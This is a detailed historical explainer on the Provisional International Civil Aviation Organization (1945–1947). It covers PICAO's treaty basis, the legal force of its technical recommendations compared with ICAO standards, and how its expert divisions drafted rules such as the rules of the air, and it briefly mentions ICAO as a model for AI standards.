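# The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization, 1945–1947, and its relevance to international AI standards

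## Why was a provisional aviation organization created in 1945?

The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) was a temporary intergovernmental body that worked from Montreal between 6 June 1945 and 4 April 1947. While governments ratified the treaty for a permanent organization, the Convention on International Civil Aviation (usually called the Chicago Convention), PICAO drafted technical rules for international flying, planned radio, weather and rescue services, and built up a staff. The permanent organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now has 193 member states and still sets the technical rules for flights between countries. Some proposals for international standards on artificial intelligence take ICAO as a model, so its origins are of interest beyond aviation history.

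### Common rules, and the first attempt at them

An aircraft can cross several countries in a day, and each country has the right to make the rules in its own airspace. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention recognises every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over that airspace, and a 1919 treaty rested on the same principle. Without some agreement, a crew could meet different signals, radio procedures and traffic rules at every border, and an inspector would have little reason to trust a foreign pilot's licence or a foreign certificate of airworthiness. ICAO's *History* lists the subjects that required worldwide uniformity: the training and licensing of personnel, communications, rules of the air and air traffic control, airworthiness, registration, meteorology and maps. The way services were provided could differ by region, because crossing the North Atlantic poses different problems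 from crossing Europe.

Governments first tried to write such rules after the First World War. The Paris Convention of 13 October 1919 set up the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), which first met in July 1922. According to *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism*, ICAO's short history of the commission, ICAN's rules filled eight annexes, A to H, covering aircraft markings, airworthiness certificates, log books, lights and traffic rules, crew licences, maps, weather information and customs. Expert sub-commissions met regularly to keep the rules up to date, helped by a secretariat in Paris that had 28 staff by 1939.

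ICAN's main weakness was that it lacked several of the world's largest states. Most of the roughly fifty sovereign states at the time were members (33 in one ICAO history, 37 in another), but the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Germany, Mexico and Brazil stayed outside. They still applied most of its guiding principles, and Germany was close to joining in 1939. ICAO gives ICAN's formal link with the League of Nations as one reason the United States refused to join. The Americas also had their own treaty, the Havana Convention of 1928, but only eleven states ratified it and it had no permanent office.

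This did little harm while airlines seldom flew beyond their own continent, but during the war military transport moved large numbers of people and goods over long distances. By 1944 nearly all European airlines had stopped flying or were running a minimal service, while American ones prospered. These changes made it hard to defend a set of international rules that did not include the United States.

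ICAN's rules were also out of date after five years of inactivity during the war. They had no annex on rescue, and their annex on radio never took effect because states never ratified the 1935 protocol that contained it. ICAN's members agreed on an earlier revision of the Paris Convention in June 1929, but the part that gave every state an equal vote came into force only in May 1933. This record gave reason to doubt that governments would ratify a new air treaty quickly.

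### The Chicago Conference

A temporary body was part of the US plan from the start. On 11 September 1944 the US government invited 53 governments, along with the Danish and Thai ministers in Washington, to a conference on civil aviation. The invitation, quoted in ICAO's *1944*, asked delegates to arrange provisional air routes at once and to "set up an interim council" that would study international aviation and recommend improvements. It asked them only to "discuss the principles and methods" of adopting a new convention, so the finished permanent treaty was more than the invitation had required. President Roosevelt argued that the world could not "afford to wait several years for its air communications."

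Fifty-two states took part in the International Civil Aviation Conference, held at the Stevens Hotel in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944. Accounts that give 54 include the Danish and Thai ministers, who attended as observers without a vote. Saudi Arabia declined the invitation, and the Soviet Union recalled its delegation when it was already on the way.

Four technical committees shared the work, one each on a permanent convention and organization, technical standards and procedures, provisional air routes, and the interim council. ICAO's list of their officers shows that much of the effort was technical. The standards committee had ten subcommittees, covering communications, rules of the air, licensing, airworthiness, registration, meteorology, maps, customs, accident investigation, and publications. Its reporting delegate was Edward Warner, an American aviation official who became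 the first President of ICAO's Council in 1947. The interim council committee, under Hahnemann Guimaraes of Brazil, had two subcommittees, one on the council's composition and one on its powers.

Disagreements over commercial questions nearly caused the conference to fail. Australia and New Zealand wanted international ownership of the main long-distance air services, but the committee on the convention rejected this early. Britain wanted an international authority with discretion to allocate routes, fix fares and decide how often airlines could fly. Canada wanted such an authority to follow fixed formulas, and the United States wanted to limit it to technical and consultative powers. The British, American and Canadian delegations held closed talks from 12 to 20 November but did not settle the main dispute, and Roosevelt and Churchill then took it up by telegram. The hardest point was the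 right of an airline to pick up and set down passengers at intermediate stops on a route through several countries. The delegates eventually moved the contested commercial rights out of the Convention and into separate agreements that each state could choose whether to join.

The technical subcommittees had no such trouble. Within a few weeks they drafted twelve annexes, lettered A to L, which run to some 188 printed pages. The conference closed with these results:

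- the Chicago Convention, which restated the basic law of international flight and served as the constitution of ICAO;
- the Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation, which created PICAO for at most three years;
- the International Air Services Transit Agreement, under which airlines may fly over another member's territory or land there to refuel (36 states had accepted it by 30 June 1947);
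- the International Air Transport Agreement, which added rights to carry passengers and cargo between countries and never had more than 17 parties;
- the draft annexes, for later attachment to the Convention;
- a standard form for air route agreements between two states.

Norway, Belgium, Brazil, South Africa and other countries signed the Convention during 1945, according to the dated signatures in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953), the British government's print of the treaties. A short history by ICAO is therefore wrong to say that 52 nations had signed by 7 December 1944.

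### Why there was a second, quicker treaty

Delegates expected ratification of the Convention to take a long time. ICAO's introduction to the conference proceedings describes the interim council as a body to function until states had ratified a full convention, "which might take as long as three years." Article I of the Interim Agreement also limited PICAO's life to three years.

Both treaties needed 26 states to take effect, but they differed in how a state bound itself. The Convention required ratification, a government's formal confirmation of a treaty it has signed, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament first. Each state then had to deposit an instrument of ratification in Washington. Under the Interim Agreement, a government had only to notify the United States that it considered itself bound, which it could do by declaring that its delegate's signature counted as acceptance.

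| | Interim Agreement | Chicago Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 7 December 1944 | 7 December 1944 |
| States needed | 26 | 26 |
| How a signatory bound itself | Notice of acceptance | Deposit of a ratification |
| 26th state | 6 June 1945 | 5 March 1947 |
| Waiting period | None | 30 days |
| In force | 6 June 1945 | 4 April 1947 |
| Time from opening | 181 days (six months) | 848 days (almost 28 months) |

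The waiting period accounts for little of the gap. Without it, the Convention would still have taken 818 days to enter into force, about four and a half times as long as the Interim Agreement.

On the day PICAO came into being, according to a footnote in the official US text of the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944), 30 states had accepted that agreement. Only Poland had ratified the Convention. By the end of 1946 the Convention still had just 14 states, counting Argentina, which had adhered without signing. Then came a rush. Seven states deposited their ratifications on 1 March 1947 alone, among them Britain, India and Australia, and Spain became the 26th four days later. (The British table also has a line for Liechtenstein, which Switzerland's ratification covered.)

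The same governments joined one treaty quickly but were slow to join the other, so reluctance to join the new system cannot fully explain the delay. The dates below come from Her Majesty's Stationery Office.

| State | Accepted the Interim Agreement | Ratified the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 30 December 1944 | 13 February 1946 |
| Netherlands | 11 January 1945 | 26 March 1947 |
| Norway | 30 January 1945 | 5 May 1947 |
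| United States | 8 February 1945 | 9 August 1946 |
| United Kingdom | 31 May 1945 | 1 March 1947 |
| France | 5 June 1945 | 25 March 1947 |

The Dutch and Norwegian governments were still in exile in London when they accepted the Interim Agreement. They could notify Washington of their acceptance, but they had no sitting parliament at home to approve a treaty. The official US text is published in a section for "international agreements other than treaties", which means the president could also accept the agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

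Procedure was probably not the only cause. The Interim Agreement also committed states to less, since it created a "technical and advisory" body with a fixed end date and let members leave on six months' notice. A state that ratified the Convention could not give notice for the first three years, and its withdrawal took effect a year after notice. PICAO's existence may have slowed ratification a little, because governments could take part in the technical work without ratifying.

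The Interim Agreement also set a deadline for states elected to PICAO's first executive council, which gave them an incentive to accept quickly. The Convention had no comparable incentive. The conference elected the council members on 6 December 1944, and under Article XVI an elected state lost its seat unless it accepted the agreement within six months of 7 December. All twenty met the deadline, but Chile, Iraq, France, China, Colombia and Turkey accepted only between 4 and 6 June 1945. Without those six, the total number of acceptances would have been 24, two short of the number needed.

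### PICAO's parts and its dates

All member states met in the Interim Assembly, where each had one vote. The Interim Council, the executive body, had seats for up to 21 states and decided at its first session to meet almost continuously in Montreal. The Secretariat was the permanent staff, led by a Secretary General whom the Council appointed.

National experts did most of the drafting in technical divisions, each responsible for one subject such as meteorology or airworthiness. The Council sent the results to member states as "Recommendations for Standards, Practices and Procedures" (PICAO Recommendations). Their successors under the Chicago Convention are the Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs). ICAO's Council adopts the SARPs and publishes them as Annexes to the Convention, each covering one subject.

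Since no Assembly yet existed, the delegates at Chicago chose the first Interim Council themselves. They filled twenty seats and kept one open for the Soviet Union. The first vote gave seven seats to Latin American states and none to India, which had about 400 million people and lay across important air routes. Norway offered to give up its seat. Cuba then offered its own instead, and India joined the Council by acclamation.

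| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 October 1919 | States sign the Paris Convention |
| July 1922 | ICAN holds its first session |
| 1 November – 7 December 1944 | Chicago Conference |
| 6 June 1945 | The Interim Agreement enters into force and PICAO begins |
| 15 August 1945 | The Interim Council opens its first session in Montreal |
| September – October 1945 | The technical divisions start work |
| 21 May – 7 June 1946 | The Interim Assembly meets in Montreal |
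| 5 March 1947 | The Convention reaches 26 states |
| 4 April 1947 | The Convention enters into force and ICAO replaces PICAO |
| 6 – 27 May 1947 | ICAO holds its first Assembly |

Some histories place the Interim Assembly in 1945, probably because PICAO was created that year. ICAO's *1945-1946*, a chronicle of the provisional period, gives the 1946 dates above. New Zealand's delegates described the meeting to their House of Representatives in *Report by the New Zealand Delegation* (1946).

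ICAN kept operating after PICAO began, although people often assume that it ended then. The Paris Convention remained in force between its members until the Chicago Convention replaced it, and those members needed usable rules in the meantime. ICAN's expert committees met in Paris from 9 April to 5 May 1945 to compare its annexes with the Chicago drafts, so that the eventual changeover would be smooth. In August 1945, ICAN adopted many of the resulting changes at a session in London, as the Interim Council was first meeting in Montreal. The two organizations shared a Secretary General, the Frenchman Albert Roper, for more than a year and a half. ICAN held its last session in Dublin in October 1946 and closed on 31 December 1947, almost nine months after PICAO ended.

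## What could PICAO require of its member states?

PICAO had little power over its member states. The Interim Council could approve a technical rule and send it to every member, and members had promised in advance to apply such rules "as rapidly as possible". But they had no deadline, and a state that did nothing lost no rights. ICAO later received a stricter procedure, though it also let states opt out.

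### How PICAO took decisions

Article I of the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* made PICAO an advisory body and limited its existence to three years. PICAO would end sooner if a permanent convention came into force or another conference agreed on different arrangements, and it ultimately lasted 22 months.

Each state had one vote in the Interim Assembly, which decided by a simple majority of those present, provided that more than half of all members attended. The Assembly elected the Council, approved the budget, shared out the costs and reviewed the Council's reports. It could also delegate powers to the Council, but not the power to impose technical rules, because the Assembly did not have that power itself.

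Decisions of the Interim Council needed a majority of all its members, including any who were absent. That meant 11 votes when 20 seats were filled, and still 11 after Ireland took the twenty-first seat in 1946. Staying away or abstaining had the same effect as voting no. A state without a seat could join the discussion of a decision that especially concerned it, but could not vote. Nobody who helped run an international airline, or had money in one, could represent a state on the Council.

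Three committees worked under the Council, and any member state could appoint a representative to them. The technical work belonged to the Committee on Air Navigation, which had these tasks under Article III, section 6:

- to study, interpret and advise on standards and procedures in a list of subjects that ran from radio systems and airworthiness to customs and accident investigation;
- to recommend minimum requirements and standard procedures in those subjects, and to "take all possible steps to secure the application" of them;
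- to continue preparing technical documents for attachment to the Chicago Convention.

Despite the wording about securing application, the Council could not order governments to act. It could send them the committee's reports and make recommendations to them, individually or as a group. The drafts therefore served as advice at the time and were later used to write the Annexes.

### The duty to apply the recommendations

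Article XIII set out the member states' commitments. They promised to send the Council copies of their aviation agreements and to make their airlines file statistics. In section 3 they also undertook "to apply, as rapidly as possible, in their national civil aviation practices" the recommendations of the Chicago Conference and those that the Council would make later.

There are good reasons to call this a legal obligation. The drafters of both treaties used the verb "undertake" for firm duties, such as the duty to prosecute people who break the rules of the air. States also accepted recommendations that nobody had yet written. They had no procedure for rejecting a recommendation or for blocking one by collective vote.

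New Zealand's delegates to the Interim Assembly reported in *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) that the PICAO Recommendations needed no special steps to become binding, because states "were obliged under Article XIII" to apply them.

Other evidence suggests that the rules were not fully binding. They were called recommendations, and the lawyer Jochen Erler wrote in *The Regulatory Functions of ICAN and ICAO* (1964) that PICAO had "only advisory powers". The Assembly also asked the Council to finalize a set of rules on customs, immigration and health checks and submit them to states for action under Article XIII. In the same resolution, it asked for a separate draft of the parts that might suit "a binding multilateral agreement". This second request would have made little sense if Article XIII had already made the rules fully binding.

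The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates PICAO's Recommendations from the promise that states made in Article XIII. A Recommendation was not binding by itself. The promise was binding, but it only required states to work towards applying the Recommendations. A government would have broken the treaty by announcing that it would never apply any of them, but not if it was still working towards applying them, and nobody had the authority to decide that it was taking too long.

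This left states a great deal of discretion. Each judged for itself what was possible with its money, staff and equipment. The duty covered national "practices", so an instruction to officials might be enough where changing the law was difficult.

Section 3 was also limited to the subjects on the Committee on Air Navigation's list, which had no heading for airline operating practices. PICAO nevertheless issued recommendations on those practices, and a state could have argued that it had never promised to apply them. Article 37 of the Convention avoids this problem by ending a similar list with any other matters that concern the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation".

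### What followed from ignoring a recommendation

A state that ignored a PICAO Recommendation did not have to tell anyone, and the Council had no duty to report the failure. The Council could settle a dispute only when all the parties expressly asked it to, and its opinion was advisory unless they had agreed beforehand to accept its decision. The Assembly could suspend a member's vote, but only for not paying its contributions.

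A state's airlines also did not suffer abroad if the state failed to follow PICAO's recommendations. Under Article X, members had to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness and crew licences. The one exception was that a state could refuse, for flights over its own territory, to recognise licences that another country had issued to the refusing state's nationals. The duty to recognise did not depend on the standard behind the certificate or licence, so a country could license pilots on easier terms than PICAO recommended and the other members still had to accept those licences.

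Under Article 33 of the Convention, states must recognise a foreign certificate only if the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. The Interim Agreement left out this condition. Its drafters may have had nothing to refer to, since no such standards were in force before 1947, but the omission removed what could have been the strongest incentive to comply.

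A PICAO Recommendation could still acquire legal force through national law. Foreign aircraft had to obey the rules of the country they were flying over, and that country had to prosecute offenders. If a government wrote a recommended traffic rule into its own regulations, every foreign crew in its airspace had to follow it. This did not work over the oceans, where no country's airspace rules applied. Under Article 12 of the Convention, the rules in force over the high seas are those made under the Convention, but the Interim Agreement has no equivalent provision.

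PICAO had one real sanction, which came from a separate treaty, the International Air Services Transit Agreement on overflight and refuelling stops. The agreement gave certain functions to ICAO's Council and Assembly, which PICAO's Council and Assembly performed until ICAO existed. A state that thought another's action under the agreement was causing it "injustice or hardship" could complain to the Council. If the other state then unreasonably failed to correct the problem, the Assembly could suspend its transit rights by a two-thirds vote. This sanction applied only to states that had joined the Transit Agreement, and it was not a general penalty for ignoring technical recommendations.

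### The Convention's procedure

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits states to work together for "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules. It also directs ICAO to adopt standards and recommended practices (SARPs). Article 54 gives that task to the Council, which calls them Annexes "for convenience".

Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council must vote for an Annex at a meeting called for that purpose, which means 14 votes if all 21 seats of the original Council are counted. (Erler lists the number of votes needed among the article's problems of interpretation.) The Council then submits the Annex to every contracting state, and it takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council chooses, unless a majority of the states register their disapproval in the meantime. With 26 parties, 14 would have had to object. Governments that do nothing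 therefore help the rule to pass, whereas under an ordinary treaty their inaction would delay it.

Under Article 38, a state can still depart from a standard that has taken effect if it finds full compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. It must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When the Council amends an existing standard, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice or explain what it will do. The Council then informs all the other states.

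So a state may also decline to adopt an ICAO standard, but it must then openly declare that it has not adopted it. On paper, the Interim Agreement was stricter in one respect, since it gave no state a right to differ permanently. In practice, the Convention required more of states, because other governments and airlines can act on a declared difference.

Many of PICAO's members already knew a stricter system. ICAN could change its technical annexes by vote, and the changes bound its members without ratification, as Erler explains, although in practice ICAN softened this with departure clauses and recommendations. When ICAN's members revised the Paris Convention in 1929, the US delegation said that its government "could not well agree" to wider authority to make binding rules. The Chicago Convention combined majority adoption with national exceptions, so ICAO could make rules centrally while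 each government kept the final say in its own territory.

### One rule under both treaties

Suppose, for example, that the experts propose that the captain of an international passenger flight must have at least 1,000 hours of flying experience. Country A already requires this. Country B requires 600, has a shortage of pilots and does not intend to change its rule. Twelve of the 21 Council members support the proposal.

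Under the Interim Agreement, the rule passes with one vote to spare. The Council sends it to all members, including B, which has already promised to apply such recommendations as rapidly as possible. B decides that 1,000 hours is not yet possible and carries on as before. It does not have to tell anyone, and A must keep accepting B's licences. A can raise the matter in Montreal or ask for arbitration, but B can decline. A can also leave PICAO on six months' notice under Article XIV, but leaving would not make B's captains more experienced.

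Under the Convention, the same twelve votes are two too few. The supporters must win over two more Council members, perhaps by lowering the figure or delaying the starting date. If they find the votes without changing the figure, the other states have at least the period set by the Council to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority objects.

B must then notify ICAO that it still requires only 600 hours, and the Council tells all the other member states. Under Article 39, B must also endorse each such captain's licence with the ways the holder falls short. Article 40 bars a captain with an endorsed licence from international flights unless the countries on the route give permission. These provisions do not at first apply to licences issued before the first anniversary of the standard's adoption, but five years after adoption they apply to every licence still valid.

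| | PICAO Recommendation | ICAO standard |
|---|---|---|
| Council votes needed | 11 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Can member states block it? | No | Yes, by majority disapproval |
| Starting date | None; "as rapidly as possible" | Within three months, or later if the Council decides |
| B keeps its 600-hour rule | B need not tell anyone | B must notify ICAO at once |
| B's captains in A's airspace | A must recognise their licences | A may refuse them |
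| A brings a dispute | Council acts only if B agrees | Council decides at A's request |

The last row matters less than it seems to. Under Article 84, the Council can decide a disagreement about the Convention or its Annexes when one state applies, and a state that defies the decision can lose its vote. But B gave the notice that Article 38 requires, so A would probably have no breach to complain of. A's useful remedy is to refuse B's captains. The Council's duty under Article 54 to report violations of the Convention would matter more if B had kept its lower standard secret.

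### The Assembly's decision not to seek binding force

In May and June 1946, the Interim Assembly considered whether to make some of PICAO's rules legally binding. The agenda of its air navigation commission included the "desirability of drafting special agreements" to do this for parts of the PICAO Recommendations. The air transport commission had a matching item for the rules on customs and immigration.

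PICAO's technical rules were recommendations, which member states were not legally bound to follow. In Resolution XXIII, the PICAO Assembly called the arrangement under the Interim Agreement "a satisfactory interim procedure" and judged that it would be "premature at this time" to try to make the recommendations legally binding. It also gave the Council the task of considering how to improve the Convention, using what states learned from applying the recommendations under Article XIII. The provisional period was thus meant to test the permanent Convention as well as the technical rules. Amending the Convention would not be easy, though, because Article 94 requires two thirds of the Assembly to approve an amendment and then at least two thirds of the contracting states to ratify it.

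The New Zealand delegates thought that extra steps were unnecessary because a duty already existed. The resolution's reasoning is slightly different, since it implies that binding force might be desirable later.

There was a good practical case for waiting. The special agreements would have been new treaties, and governments were already slow to ratify the Convention. Only nine had done so by June 1946. The Assembly had just asked the others to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947, after which ICAO's Council could adopt standards without a separate treaty for each subject. An Annex might therefore have replaced a special agreement soon after the agreement came into force.

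The rules were also new and had been written in a hurry. In its next resolution, the Assembly acknowledged that member states had found it hard to keep up with the technical meetings. It asked that drafts normally circulate at least ninety days before a meeting, and that states have reasonable time to study the final reports before the Council acted on them. Governments could more easily accept rules written this quickly if they were free to delay the ones that proved unworkable.

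President Truman argued against relying on advice in a message to the US Senate on 11 June 1946, a few days after the Assembly closed. He wrote that PICAO "lacks full powers" and that under it "the safety regulations cannot be finished or made fully effective" (Truman Library, 1946). Meanwhile, he warned, countries and airlines were developing their own rules and operating practices as traffic grew. Once airlines have trained crews and bought equipment to suit different national rules, a common standard costs more to introduce.

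Truman was trying to persuade senators to approve the Convention, so he had a reason to stress PICAO's weakness. His argument was also compatible with Resolution XXIII, since both he and the Assembly wanted the permanent organization to start soon. It is a stronger argument against a long provisional period than against doing without special agreements for a few months.

The New Zealand Delegation gave a more favourable account, reporting "widespread evidence" that member states, including New Zealand, were applying the recommendations as far as practicable. This was the delegation's impression, and it gave no figures for any rule or country. Stronger legal wording might not have changed much, since members had made an equally firm promise to file airline statistics and hardly any had done so.

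The Assembly seems to have been right not to draft new treaties, but it missed an easier improvement. It could have asked every state to report which recommendations it was applying and where its own rules differed. The request would not have had to be binding, and it would have given pilots and airlines the most useful part of Article 38 before the Convention took effect. Resolution XXIII contains no such request, and it left the Council without a systematic way to collect the experience it was supposed to use to improve the Convention.

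### How governments accepted these duties at home

PICAO's lack of power made it easier for governments to join. Nine weeks after the Chicago Conference, the United States accepted the Interim Agreement as an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote. According to Erler, it could use this form because PICAO had only advisory powers. The Convention did go to the Senate, which received it on 12 March 1945 and did not approve it until 25 July 1946.

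The United States qualified its acceptance only by stating that its contributions to PICAO's expenses were "subject to the requirements of its constitutional processes", which in practice meant that Congress had to provide the money. Afghanistan and Egypt made similar statements about needing legal authority to pay. The footnote recording these conditions in the official US text of the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* includes none about Article XIII, so governments apparently saw no need to qualify their promise to apply future technical rules.

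Erler adds that the executive agreement was "quite controversial" in the United States, and cites 1945 letters between Senator Bilbo and the Acting Secretary of State, Joseph Grew. The wider dispute was about how far presidents could go in making aviation agreements without the Senate. Wagner, in *The Colonial Airlines Case*, traces the practice of bypassing the Senate partly to its slowness. In May 1928 President Coolidge asked Congress for up to $250 a year for US participation in an international committee of air law experts. Nobody seriously objected, but the Senate didn't pass the resolution until February 1931.

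Some senators wanted to stop the practice. In 1946 the Senate Committee on Commerce declared that agreements giving foreign airlines access to US routes were "illegal and void" without the public hearings required by US law, and that they did not bind the country until the Senate had ratified them as treaties. The committee was mainly concerned with commercial rights, above all the Bermuda Agreement that the United States had made with Britain that February. PICAO's technical advice gave senators much less to object to. But if the Assembly had made that advice legally binding, the argument for not submitting the Interim Agreement to the Senate would have been weaker.

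The Philippines followed a different sequence, joining before its Senate had concurred. According to a note in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library (1945), the government deposited its instrument with the United States on 23 March 1946. (The same note says the agreement entered into force for the Philippines on 22 March, so one of the dates is probably wrong.) The Senate concurred only on 5 September 1946, more than five months after the country had become a member and after Philippine delegates had taken part in the Interim Assembly. The Philippines had become independent from the United States in July, which may explain the delay.

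## How did PICAO draft its technical standards?

PICAO mostly revised existing drafts. Delegates at Chicago wrote twelve draft annexes in 1944, and governments had about six months to propose changes before PICAO began work. The technical divisions, which were groups of national experts, then rewrote the drafts. The Air Navigation Committee reviewed the results, and the Interim Council approved them and sent them to member states as PICAO Recommendations. The rules of the air went from the experts' first meeting to Council approval in less than five months. Large aviation administrations could keep up with that pace, but many smaller ones had trouble.

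### The drafts written at Chicago

The conference intended its draft annexes to guide national practice until the Chicago Convention came into force, after which ICAO's Council could formally adopt them. In Resolution II of its Final Act, the conference urged states to move their practices towards the drafts as far and as fast as they could.

For nine of the twelve drafts, ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* gives a corresponding ICAN annex.

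| Draft | Subject | ICAN annex |
|---|---|---|
| A | Airways systems | None |
| B | Communications | None in force |
| C | Rules of the air | D |
| D | Air traffic control | D |
| E | Licensing of aircrew and mechanics | E |
| F | Log books | C |
| G | Airworthiness | B |
| H | Registration and identification marks | A |
| I | Meteorology | G |
| J | Maps and charts | F |
| K | Customs procedures and manifests | H |
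| L | Search and rescue, accident investigation | None |

Most of the Chicago subcommittees were writing about matters that European governments had been regulating jointly since the 1920s, though they did not necessarily use the same wording.

The conference ran out of time to draft an annex on aircraft operations (how airlines plan and conduct flights), so PICAO's experts had to write it from scratch.

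Between the end of the conference and June 1945, governments studied the drafts at home and proposed changes. This review did not delay PICAO, which did not exist yet because governments were still accepting the Interim Agreement.

### The technical divisions

The Interim Council set up the divisions at its first session in August 1945, and they began meeting in September and October. A division was a periodic meeting of specialists from member states. Secretariat staff helped the specialists, and interested organizations sent observers. In 1946 the Interim Assembly allowed the Council to invite former enemy states to these meetings as non-voting participants.

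The New Zealand Delegation listed ten subjects on which the divisions had produced recommendations by the time of the Assembly. Two more divisions dealt with border formalities and with new radio systems.

| Division | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Rules of the Air and Air Traffic Control (RAC) | How aircraft avoid each other, and how controllers direct them |
| Communications (COM) | Radio messages and radio aids to navigation |
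| Meteorology (MET) | Weather reports and forecasts, and the codes for sending them |
| Aerodromes, Air Routes and Ground Aids (AGA) | Airfields, routes and equipment on the ground |
| Aeronautical Maps and Charts (MAP) | Maps for aircrew |
| Personnel Licensing (PEL) | Qualifications of aircrew and mechanics |
| Airworthiness (AIR) | The safety of the aircraft itself |
| Airline Operating Practices (OPS) | How airlines conduct flights |
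| Search and Rescue (SAR) | Finding and helping aircraft in distress |
| Accident Investigation | Inquiries after a crash |
| Facilitation (FAL) | Customs, immigration and public health checks |
| Special Radio Technical Division (COT) | Choice of radio systems and coordination of research |

The RAC division worked on two drafts, rules of the air and air traffic control, which a single subcommittee had also handled at Chicago. The Council split draft L into separate standards for rescue and for accident investigation. The Special Radio Technical Division started much later than the others. It held its first session in Montreal from 30 October to 23 November 1946, according to *II—Report of the Cot Division*, after its members had spent weeks watching equipment demonstrations in Britain, the United States and Canada.

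### Review and approval

The Interim Agreement made the Air Navigation Committee (the treaty's "Committee on Air Navigation") responsible for preparing technical documents, but in practice the committee left the drafting to the divisions. In *The Air Navigation Commission of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, a McGill University thesis that relies almost entirely on ICAO's own papers, Shetty (1957) writes that this was because the committee's members were not technical experts. The treaty did not require them to have technical qualifications, and the committee normally had about eighteen members, which Shetty thought too many for technical work.

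The divisions were formally subcommittees of the Air Navigation Committee, but PICAO soon gave them a higher standing. Rules of procedure dated 21 December 1945 described a division as a technical committee of the Council and let it start work on its own initiative. The Air Navigation Committee still controlled the agenda, could give the divisions instructions, and advised the Council on when and where they should meet.

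When the committee disagreed with a division's report, it could send the report back, postpone a decision, or pass the report to the Council with a note of the disagreement, but it did not rewrite the report. Its chairman said that the committee had not thought it could "materially alter" such reports, and that its main function was coordination, which included stopping two divisions from doing the same work. The Secretariat did the redrafting. If a redraft changed a division's meaning, the committee preferred to act on the original.

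Most of the minutes Shetty cites date from 1947 to 1949, after PICAO had become ICAO. But the committee kept the same kind of membership, and the chairman was describing its past practice, so PICAO's reviews were probably much the same.

This arrangement kept the experts' work intact and saved time, but it meant that the main technical review involved little technical scrutiny. If a division made a mistake, or wrote a rule that suited only the countries present, the committee was unlikely to notice unless another division or a government objected.

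The committee was still a bottleneck. Divisions, regional meetings, member states, the Council, its President and the Secretary General could all add items to its agenda, and nobody sorted them by importance. Shetty found that the committee was constantly behind schedule. The University of Cologne's library list, *Bestandsliste ICAO nach Box sortiert*, includes a Council paper of 2 June 1947 on the committee's 54th interim report. If the committee numbered its reports from the start of PICAO, it was sending the Council more than two a month.

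After the Council approved a division's final report, the Secretariat sent it to the member states. These reports were part of a large volume of mail. According to ICAO's postal history, PICAO began numbering its outgoing mail consecutively in May 1946, and an envelope from 18 December that year carries the number 26414. PICAO's journal was also meant to keep governments informed, but it did this poorly, and a monthly bulletin took over the task in November 1946.

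### An example: the rules of the air

The rules of the air set out which aircraft must give way, what signals to use, and how to fly by sight or by instruments. Pilots from different countries have to follow the same rules because they have no time to compare regulations when their aircraft are about to meet. The dates for most of the steps below come from the foreword to ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2005).

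| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November – December 1944 | A Chicago subcommittee writes draft C |
| December 1944 – June 1945 | States propose changes |
| October 1945 | The RAC Division holds its first session and agrees recommendations |
| 25 February 1946 | The Interim Council approves them |
| February 1946 | PICAO publishes them in the first part of Doc 2010 |
| December 1946 – January 1947 | The RAC Division reviews Doc 2010 and proposes SARPs |
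| 15 April 1948 | ICAO's Council adopts the SARPs as Annex 2 |
| 15 September 1948 | Annex 2 takes effect |
| 1 January 1949 | States are due to have implemented it |
| 27 November 1951 | ICAO's Council adopts a completely new text |

The Interim Council approved the rules on the last day of its third session and did not meet again until 2 April. If the publication date is right, PICAO released the document within three days of the vote.

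ICAO replaced the drafts' letters with numbers because an order based on the English alphabet could have confused readers of other languages. Draft C, for example, became Annex 2.

The traffic rules of the Paris Convention, which predated PICAO, required that when one of two aircraft had to keep out of the other's way, "the other shall keep its course and speed". Annex 2 still gives the aircraft with the right of way this duty, in almost the same words. The rule lets the pilot who has to turn predict where the other aircraft will be. If both pilots turned, they might turn towards each other.

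The legal force of the rules changed more than this rule did, especially over the oceans. When ICAO's Council adopted Annex 2, it resolved that the Annex contained the high-seas rules that Article 12 of the Chicago Convention requires. Over the high seas, "these rules apply without exception", so no state can declare a difference there.

ICAO also had to divide the text into standards and recommended practices. A standard is a specification that states must apply uniformly for safety or regularity, and a state that cannot comply must notify the Council. Uniform application of a recommended practice is only desirable, and states promise to try to follow it. The 1948 edition of Annex 2 contained both kinds, but the 1951 edition, which ICAO describes as a complete revision and rearrangement, contained only standards.

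PICAO therefore produced a usable text quickly, less than fifteen months after the Chicago Conference, but that text was far from final. Almost 26 months passed between the Interim Council's approval and the adoption of Annex 2. More than a year of this was legally unavoidable, because ICAO could not adopt anything before it came into being in April 1947. Adoption then took another year, even though the experts had finished their proposals in January 1947.

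### Why the drafting was quick

ICAO estimates that a new standard now takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. PICAO was faster, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because its rules were only recommendations, so governments had less reason to argue over every sentence. Still, PICAO worked on a dozen subjects at once, and its first experts met only weeks after the Interim Council did.

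The inherited drafts were a large part of the reason. They settled what each set of rules would cover, and governments had already sent in their comments when the divisions met. But the drafts cannot be the whole explanation, because the operations experts had no Chicago draft, and PICAO had still sent out recommendations on airline operating practices by the time of the Assembly.

Governments also lent specialists from their national administrations, so PICAO did not have to recruit them. It had only 85 staff in January 1946, too few to write detailed rules on airworthiness, weather codes and pilot licensing at the same time. With the specialists' help, several divisions could work in parallel. The specialists could also later explain the rules to their colleagues at home.

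The Interim Council's promise to stay in "substantially continuous session" probably helped too, although the Council was in session on only about 57 per cent of days from its opening on 15 August 1945 until PICAO ended, based on the session dates in ICAO's postal history. It held 66 meetings in that time.

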